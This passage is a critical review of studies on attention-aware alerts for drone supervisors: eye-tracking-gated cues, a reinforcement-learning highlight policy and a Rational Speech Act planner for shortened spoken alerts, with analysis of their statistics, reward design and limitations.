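A supervisor who is already looking at a problem does not need a highlight to point it out. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, built a system that uses an eye tracker to hold back such cues. It waits three seconds after a critical change, then shows a message, changes a colour or makes a red box blink only if the supervisor has not yet looked at the relevant part of the screen.

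The participants were 25 students with military connections, most of them in officer training. Each commanded a simulated mission to bring a convoy through hostile territory while three drones searched for missiles ahead of it. Simulated operators flew the drones. The participant watched several large displays, held or rerouted the convoy, and reassigned drones. Twice per run, the researchers called the participant away to do another task. Half of the score, which was out of 100, depended on the convoy's remaining health, and the rest depended on the time taken and the late air strikes that the participant reported.

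Each participant did one run with the cues and one without, and half had the cues first. Two participants have no results with the cues because of eye-tracker problems. Scores were higher with the cues on average (p = 0.013), but the improvement appeared only among people who had the cues in their second run. Those who had them first scored about the same in both runs.

Practice probably explains this pattern. If both the cues and having already done one run raise scores, people who get the cues second benefit from both in the same run, so their scores rise a lot. People who get the cues first benefit from the cues in one run and from practice in the other, so their scores change little if the two effects are about equal. Averaging the two groups removes the practice effect, so the experiment still provides some evidence that the cues help, but about half of the large gain in the group that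 got the cues second would be due to practice. Jei and colleagues also consider that the cues may help trained people more than beginners, and they recommend a test in which one group works with the cues and another without.

It is less clear how the cues helped. After the interviews, Jei and colleagues reported that 88% of participants had not noticed the cues, which is surprising because they were blinking red boxes and warning messages. They interpret this as a sign that the cues were unobtrusive, and suggest that participants may have used the information without being aware of it. Participants may also have read the messages without realising that they were specific to that run. One participant who remembered the cues reported moving drones sooner because of them.

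The eye-tracking data do not show how the cues might work either. The median participant looked at the message area, one of the places where cues appeared, for 4.7 seconds with the cues and 6.1 without. This difference was not significant, and people should have looked there longer with the cues if the cues worked by drawing their eyes. Of 16 comparisons, the only two significant ones concerned the convoy's health bar, which people watched for 13 seconds with the cues and 19 without, possibly just because the convoy was in worse condition without them. The cues also did not reliably shorten the time people took to make a decision after an interruption.

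The experiment's main limitation is that it compared cues that depend on gaze with no cues at all. A plain alert for every critical change might have helped as much or more, so the result does not show that tracking the commander's eyes added anything.

Wu and Feit's data allow a rough guess at how much the eye tracker would help a drone supervisor. If people notice unmarked events at a steady rate, which fits the study's averages reasonably well, they would notice about a quarter of them within three seconds. A system that waited three seconds before highlighting an event would therefore avoid about one highlight in four. The remaining highlights would appear three seconds late, raising the average response time for those events from about 1.3 seconds to 4.3. That delay would be hard to justify for a failing rotor but more acceptable for a slowly draining battery.

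False alerts would remain a problem. If supervisors are as likely to look at a healthy value as at a critical one in those three seconds, the wait removes a quarter of both the false and the true alerts, and 84% of the drone assistant's remaining alerts are still false. If supervisors are more likely to look at critical values, the wait removes a larger share of the true alerts than of the false ones, and the percentage of alerts that are false rises.

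The eye tracker also adds a new source of misses, because the system withholds a needed alert when the supervisor looks at a value without taking it in. A commander looking at another display will not see a cue on the map. Jei and colleagues recognise this and have begun to test whether adding sound helps.

### A price on every highlight

*Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (Klößner, Belo and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to find a strategy for highlighting information, instead of following a fixed rule such as a three-second wait. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and gradually settles on those that bring the highest total reward. Here, the program monitors four simulated drones with eight values each and decides at every moment which of the 32 values to highlight.

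The design tracks the drones' actual values separately from the supervisor's beliefs about them. The simulated supervisor starts out knowing every value. At each step, the drones' values change, the program chooses which icons to highlight, and a model of human attention picks one icon for the supervisor to look at. The model is more likely to pick a highlighted icon. Looking at an icon corrects the supervisor's belief about it, while their beliefs about the other 31 go out of date.

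The reward for each step is

R = −Σ w × |actual value − believed value| − H × (number of highlights).

The sum runs over all 32 values, and w is the importance of each. Whether a rotor is on or off has a weight of 100, and the distance to the drone's destination has a weight of 1. Klößner and colleagues set H, the penalty for showing a highlight, at 500. Both terms are negative, so the program scores highest when the supervisor's picture of the drones is accurate and the screen has few highlights.

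Suppose a rotor fails, so that its value drops from 1 to 0, but the supervisor still believes it is working. The penalty is 100 points for each step that this false belief lasts, and 500 points for each step that a highlight is shown. If future penalties count as much as present ones, a one-step highlight is worthwhile only if the supervisor would otherwise remain unaware of the failure for more than five additional steps. If the highlight has to stay on for two steps before the supervisor looks, that threshold rises to ten. The program therefore has to predict what the supervisor will look at without a highlight.

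Signal detection theory counts every true alert as a hit. But a true alert lowers this reward if the supervisor already knows about the problem, because it takes attention from the other drones without any benefit.

In one example, drone 3 was flying in dangerously strong wind when a failed rotor started working again. The program highlighted the rotor. The simulated supervisor looked at the wind speed, then at the rotor. The program then removed the highlight, although the wind was still dangerous. A simple rule that highlights every critical value for five seconds might have drawn the supervisor's attention away from the rotor and to the wind, which they had seen anyway.

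The example also shows a weakness in the reward. The program highlighted good news because the formula counts only the size of the supervisor's error, not how dangerous it is. The penalty is 100 points per step both for believing that a working rotor has failed and for believing that a failed rotor is working, though only the second mistake is likely to bring a drone down on someone. Giving the two mistakes different weights would fix this.

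Another problem is that the simulated supervisor understands whatever they look at in one look and never forgets it. In Wu and Feit's study, real people failed to respond to 4% of the highlighted events, even with 15 seconds to do so. A person who glances at the wind speed while thinking about something else may need the highlight to stay where it is.

Klößner and colleagues have so far tested the program only on simulated supervisors and describe the results as preliminary. They looked at examples of its behaviour and did not report how often it outperformed a simple rule. It often highlighted failing rotors and other large gaps between belief and reality, but it sometimes showed no highlight when one would probably have helped. To the supervisor, this would be a miss, even though the program had the correct value.

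Such misses can come from the attention model. If it underestimates how strongly a highlight draws the eye, highlighting appears to waste points, so the program doesn't highlight anything. If it overestimates the effect, the program may distract the supervisor with too many highlights. TASED-Net, the model that Klößner and colleagues chose, is not especially accurate at predicting this effect. When Wu and Feit used it to predict the share of attention that a highlighted icon would get, it was off by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with 5 for a model they built for the purpose. However, Wu and Feit's model predicts attention to only one chosen icon, while the simulation needs a probability for each of the 32.

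With a real supervisor, the program would also have to estimate what that person believes, presumably from eye tracking, which would bring back all the difficulties of distinguishing looking from checking. Klößner and colleagues plan experiments with real users. To show that the learned strategy is worth the effort, these experiments would need to compare it with plain highlights on every critical value, a comparison missing from Jei and colleagues' study.

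The penalty H would also need a different value for each modality, presumably a higher one for speech than for a highlight.

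## Spoken alerts that cannot cover every problem

A voice assistant can announce only one problem at a time. If several drones get into trouble within a few seconds, the assistant may detect every problem but not have time to announce them all. For the supervisor, the unannounced problems are misses like any others, but a better detector would not prevent them.

Das and colleagues used DroneWorld, the four-drone simulation from the first section, to test whether an assistant can save time by leaving out what the supervisor already knows. They registered their predictions and analyses in advance. All 114 participants supervised the same number of drones and heard spoken alerts. The two assistants differed in which problems they announced, when they announced them, and how many words they used.

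### Seven steps of speech

Each participant worked through 20 scenes with one of the assistants. Before each scene, a briefing listed some of the problems to come. The briefings for ten scenes covered most of the problems (26 of 35 in total), and those for the other ten covered only a few (10 of 35). After each briefing, participants marked which of the 24 values they expected to become critical.

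The scene lasted 17.25 seconds, with 1.5 seconds to get oriented and then seven steps of 2.25 seconds each. Three or four values became critical, and participants clicked on each one they noticed. The grid had no colours or highlights. Afterwards, participants marked which values they thought had been critical and said whether the assistant had been helpful, but they never saw a score.

A full alert, such as "drone 3, battery low", took three of the seven steps. A short alert, which named only the drone or only the problem, took two, and a beep took one. No alert could start until the previous one had finished.

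The baseline assistant announced problems in full, in the order they arose. It had time for two per scene and filled a leftover step with a beep. The other assistant, which Das and colleagues call the pragmatic planner, could shorten alerts, change their order and skip problems. Over the 20 scenes, the baseline gave 40 spoken alerts and the planner gave 49, of which 21 were short. Both assistants were truthful, but the planner's alerts covered 52 of the 70 problems (74%) and the baseline's only 40 (57%). If reliability means the share of critical events that get an alert, the planner was more reliable.

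### How the planner chooses its words

The planner comes from Das, Duff and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Ahead with RSA*. RSA stands for Rational Speech Act, a mathematical framework that treats understanding a message as a guess about what the speaker meant. The listener's guess is

L(p | u) ∝ S(u | p) × P(p).

Here u is the message and p is one of the 24 values it might refer to. S(u | p) is how likely a speaker is to use that message for that value, and P(p) is how strongly the listener already expected a problem there. The message "battery low" fits all four batteries equally well, so the listener chooses between them based on those expectations.

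A speaker who wants to be understood without wasting words picks the message with the highest value of

log L(p | u) − C(u),

where C(u) is the cost of saying it. Suppose each step of speech costs 0.5 and the problem is drone 1's battery. One supervisor, who has read about it in the briefing, gives it a weight of 80% and each of the other three batteries 5%. Another has no idea which battery to expect.

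| Message and listener | Chance of picking the right battery | log L | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Drone 1, battery low", either supervisor | 100% | 0 | 1.5 | −1.50 |
| "Battery low", supervisor who expects it | 84% | −0.17 | 1.0 | −1.17 |
| "Battery low", supervisor who doesn't | 25% | −1.39 | 1.0 | −2.39 |

The short alert is the better choice for the supervisor who expects the problem, and the full alert is better for the other one.

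These formulas deal with one message about a problem that the speaker has already chosen. To choose the problems too, the planner keeps an estimate of what the supervisor believes about every value. After a message, the estimated belief in a value's true state changes to

new belief = a + (1 − a) × old belief,

where a is the share of attention that the message directs to that value, which the planner takes from L. Each step's reward is the sum of these beliefs over the values that are critical at that moment. The planner tries every possible sequence of messages for the seven steps and picks the one with the highest total reward. It does not subtract a cost for each message, because a long message already costs time that another message could have used. Klößner and colleagues, by contrast, gave each highlight an explicit penalty.

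A full alert directs all attention to one value (a = 1). It raises the supervisor's belief in a problem by 90 percentage points if they had given it a 10% chance, but by only 20 points if they had given it 80%. The planner therefore uses long messages mainly for problems the supervisor doesn't expect, and shortens or skips other alerts. It weights all critical values equally, so a slowly draining battery counts as much as a dead rotor.

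### One scene with four problems

In one of the scenes, the briefing covered three of the four problems but left out the distance reading of drone 3. The two assistants used the seven steps as follows:

| Step | New problem | Planner | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drone 1 battery (in briefing) | Battery | Drone 1, battery |
| 2 | Drone 3 wind speed (in briefing) | | |
| 3 | Drone 3 distance (not in briefing) | Drone 3, distance | |
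| 4 | Drone 4 altitude (in briefing) | | Drone 3, wind speed |
| 5 | | | |
| 6 | | Altitude | |
| 7 | | | Beep |

The baseline used six steps to announce two problems that the supervisor already expected. It never mentioned the unexpected one, and the beep at the end did not indicate where to look. The planner saved one step by leaving out "drone 1", so it could announce the distance problem in full as soon as it arose and still mention the altitude.

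The planner did not announce the wind speed, so a supervisor who had forgotten that part of the briefing would have had to find it unaided. The planner announced the altitude 4.5 seconds after it became critical, when only 4.5 seconds of the scene remained. The planner's advantage therefore depends on the supervisor remembering the briefing and continuing to read the grid.

### How many problems people caught

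| | Planner | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All problems caught | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| Caught when the briefing covered few problems | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| Caught when the briefing covered most problems | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Problems outside the briefing that got an alert | 94.1% | 38.3% |
| Problems in the briefing that got an alert | 55.4% | 75.0% |
| Problems with neither a briefing nor an alert | 2.9% | 29.9% |
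| Scenes in which people found the assistant helpful | 92.9% | 83.8% |

People caught more problems with the planner, and nearly all of the advantage came from scenes with little briefing. In those scenes, they also found problems about half a second sooner. When the briefing covered most problems, neither detection nor speed differed significantly. People using the planner did not click significantly more often on healthy values (p = 0.064), so indiscriminate clicking is unlikely to explain the gain.

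Das and colleagues had predicted the opposite pattern, expecting the planner to help most when people knew most, because those people can fill in what a short alert leaves out. In their earlier simulations with 800 trials, modelling a user's knowledge had helped most when the simulated users knew more at the start.

Real supervisors can act on a briefing without waiting for an alert, which probably explains why the prediction failed. A person who expects drone 1's battery to fail can watch it, whereas a simulated listener learns very little while the assistant is silent. Almost a quarter of the baseline's alerts (24.5%) were about problems that participants had already clicked on. These alerts wasted speaking time but did little harm when the briefing covered most problems, since only six of the 35 problems in those scenes had neither a briefing nor an alert. With little briefing, 15 of 35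 problems had neither under the baseline, compared with two under the planner, so the planner could help much more.

The contrast between well-briefed and poorly briefed scenes is less certain than its p-value of about 0.00001 suggests. Each scene always came with the same briefing, so the comparison is between two fixed sets of ten scenes, a small number from which to generalise about fleets. The statistical model for detection also did not allow the planner's advantage to vary between scenes within a set. The model for participants' beliefs did, and a similar contrast there had p = 0.046. Even the overall advantage is only just significant (p = 0.041) when tested across the 70 problems rather than across people.

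### Choosing problems or shortening alerts

The planner chose which problems to announce, timed the alerts and shortened some of them, all at once. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't show how much each of these contributed, but the alert schedules in their supplement give a partial answer.

In seven of the ten scenes with little briefing, the planner gave no short alerts, only two full alerts per scene, as the baseline did. Its alerts covered 14 of the 16 problems that the briefing had left out, while the baseline's covered seven, so all of its advantage in coverage in these scenes came from choosing better which problems to announce. Most of the short alerts (15 of 21) came in the well-briefed scenes, where the planner had no significant advantage in detection.

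A third assistant that always gave complete messages but announced unexpected problems first would have been a useful comparison. It might have achieved most of the gain without people having to interpret an incomplete message.

The experiment also made speaking time scarcer than necessary. Full alerts lasted 2.845 seconds on average and short ones 1.697, but a full alert blocked the channel for three steps, or 6.75 seconds. Four full alerts played back to back take about 11.4 seconds, so in the scene above, an assistant free to start each alert as soon as the last one ended could have announced all four problems in full by about 13 seconds into the scene. The longer blocks may reasonably allow for the time people need to act on each message, but a baseline without them would have been harder to beat.

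With more drones, the assistant would run short of speaking time even without such blocks. If alerts arise at random and the assistant drops any that arise while it is speaking, the share it drops is r/(1 + r), where r is the length of an alert divided by the average time between alerts. If each drone produces one alert a minute, the assistant drops 16% of full alerts with four drones and 36% with 12. With short alerts, it drops 10% and 25%. A queue would avoid dropping alerts but would deliver some late.

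Lowering the detection threshold to reduce misses can be partly counterproductive with spoken alerts, because the extra false alerts also take time to speak and may prevent true ones from being spoken.

### Understanding an incomplete alert

After a short alert, participants' first click was on a correct value 92.7% of the time, compared with the 29% expected if they had chosen at random among the values the message could have meant. Das and colleagues see this as clear evidence that people use what they know to fill in what the message leaves out.

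But the benchmark of 29% is too easy to beat, because anyone who hears "battery low" can read the four battery values and click on the low one without having seen the briefing. Much of the high accuracy could therefore come from searching four values instead of 24. Prior knowledge also played a part. Participants had rated each value "no", "maybe" or "yes" before the scene, and each step up this scale raised the odds of clicking on that value first by 58%, after accounting for the number on display.

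When Das and colleagues excluded problems that participants had already found, as they had preregistered, the odds of acting on a short alert were less than a third of the odds for a full one. In a separate analysis of each problem, people caught 88.8% of problems after a short alert with only one correct meaning, compared with 97.3% after a full alert. The difference was smaller across all alerts, with people acting on 95.3% of short alerts and 97.9% of full ones by the end of the scene. But these last two figures include alerts about problems participants had already found. They also count a short alert with several possible meanings as understood if the participant clicked on any one of the problems it could refer to.

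Short alerts could also draw attention to several problems at once. When two critical values matched the message, people caught both 70% of the time. The catch rate per problem fell to 82.4% with two matching values and 72.7% with three, so a message like "drone 3" is brief but leaves the supervisor more to sort out.

Measured from the start of the alert, people reached a correct value about 520 milliseconds sooner with a short alert than with a full one. Measured from the end, they took 620 milliseconds longer because they had to work out the missing part, but this took less time than hearing it would have.

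This comparison probably makes short alerts look more effective than they are. According to the schedules, 18 of the planner's 21 short alerts could refer to a problem in the briefing, while 26 of its 28 full alerts named a problem the briefing had left out. People may have responded sooner to short alerts partly because they expected those problems. A fair test would use full and short alerts for the same problems.

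The order of the words may matter as well. *Timing the Message* (Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues, 2025) describes each message by its topic, its length and the word at which the listener knows enough to act. A driver who hears "slow down" followed by the reason can brake before the sentence ends. In piloting, driving and cooking tasks, a program that accounted for the delay before the listener understood a message had success rates more than 40% higher than methods that ignored it. The tests used simulated people, though, and a language model estimated when a listener would understand each message.

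DroneWorld participants responded to more than a quarter of alerts before the recording finished. In those cases, their first click came 1.1 seconds after the start of a short alert and 2.4 seconds after the start of a full one. So "battery low, drone 1" might work better than "drone 1, battery low", because a supervisor who expects the problem could act after two words and others would still hear the full message. Changing the word order would not free any time for another alert.

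### Problems that came late

The assistants differed most on problems that arose in the fourth or fifth step. The baseline had no time left to announce any of them, while the planner announced 83.2%. Participants caught 89.5% of these problems with the planner and 47.3% with the baseline.

The pooled rates differ by 42.2 percentage points. Averaging each participant's difference gives 39.6 points (95% confidence interval 29.9 to 49.3), which is the estimate used in the significance test. Both differences are very large, but they come from only six problems, five of which the planner announced. Three of the six were in scenes with little briefing, where the difference was about 63 points.

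No group worked without an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether the 47.3% was due to reliance, with people waiting for an alert that never came. A late problem left people seven to nine seconds to find one bad number among 24, with nothing to show where to look. They may also have been busy listening to alerts about other problems.

The difficulty of the search probably explains much of the low figure of 47.3%. In Wu and Feit's drone study, people found 75% of unhighlighted events within 15 seconds. At that rate, they would find about 55% in the time available for late problems in DroneWorld. This is only a rough guide, because the two displays differed and Wu and Feit's participants had some help from highlights. Still, it leaves little that only reliance on the alerts could explain.

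Participants also had little chance to learn how much they could rely on the baseline. They got no feedback, and misses are hard to notice without a cue. Some people may have noticed them anyway, since the baseline's helpfulness ratings fell over the session while the planner's stayed stable.

### What people remembered afterwards

Das and colleagues expected the planner to give people a more accurate picture of each scene once it was over, but they found no reliable difference. The average error in participants' answers was about 0.29 on the study's scale of squared error, and 0.02 lower with the planner (95% confidence interval from 0.089 lower to 0.048 higher). The data are compatible with anything from an improvement of almost a third to a worsening of about a sixth.

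One participant described clicking on a problem and then forgetting it as the next one arrived, and others may have done the same. This would matter to a supervisor who has to brief a colleague at the end of a shift or explain an accident, though it hardly matters to one who only has to react in time.

People also did not reliably find the work easier or harder with the planner. They agreed more strongly that it gave them the information they needed (p = 0.016), but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the nine questionnaire items. One participant complained that getting only part of an answer "slowed me down", while another enjoyed working out the rest.

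### When the planner has to guess

The planner had two kinds of information that a real assistant would lack. It had the contents of each participant's briefing, which participants remembered in about nine scenes out of ten. It also had advance information about which values would become critical and when, so in one scene it began saying "drone 3" a step before any of that drone's three problems had arisen. A real assistant would have to predict such problems, and some of its predictions would be false alarms.

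If the planner wrongly assumes that the supervisor expects a problem, a short alert does limited damage, because it still narrows the search to a few values. Giving no alert is riskier, and an assistant that relied on eye tracking might do that after the supervisor only glanced at the problem.

False alerts would also weaken the case for short messages. After a false "drone 1, battery low", the supervisor only has to read one battery level, but after a false "battery low", they may have to read all four to be sure that none is low. The short alert saves 1.15 seconds of speech but adds three readings, so it takes more time overall if each reading takes longer than about 0.4 seconds. With the hypothetical drone assistant from the first section, 98 of the 116 alerts would require these extra readings.

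The planner's silence is also harder to interpret than an ordinary alarm's. It may mean that all the drones are healthy, but the planner also gives no alert for problems it classes as already known to the supervisor. Supervisors who treat silence as an all-clear would miss these problems, which they are expected to handle without an alert.
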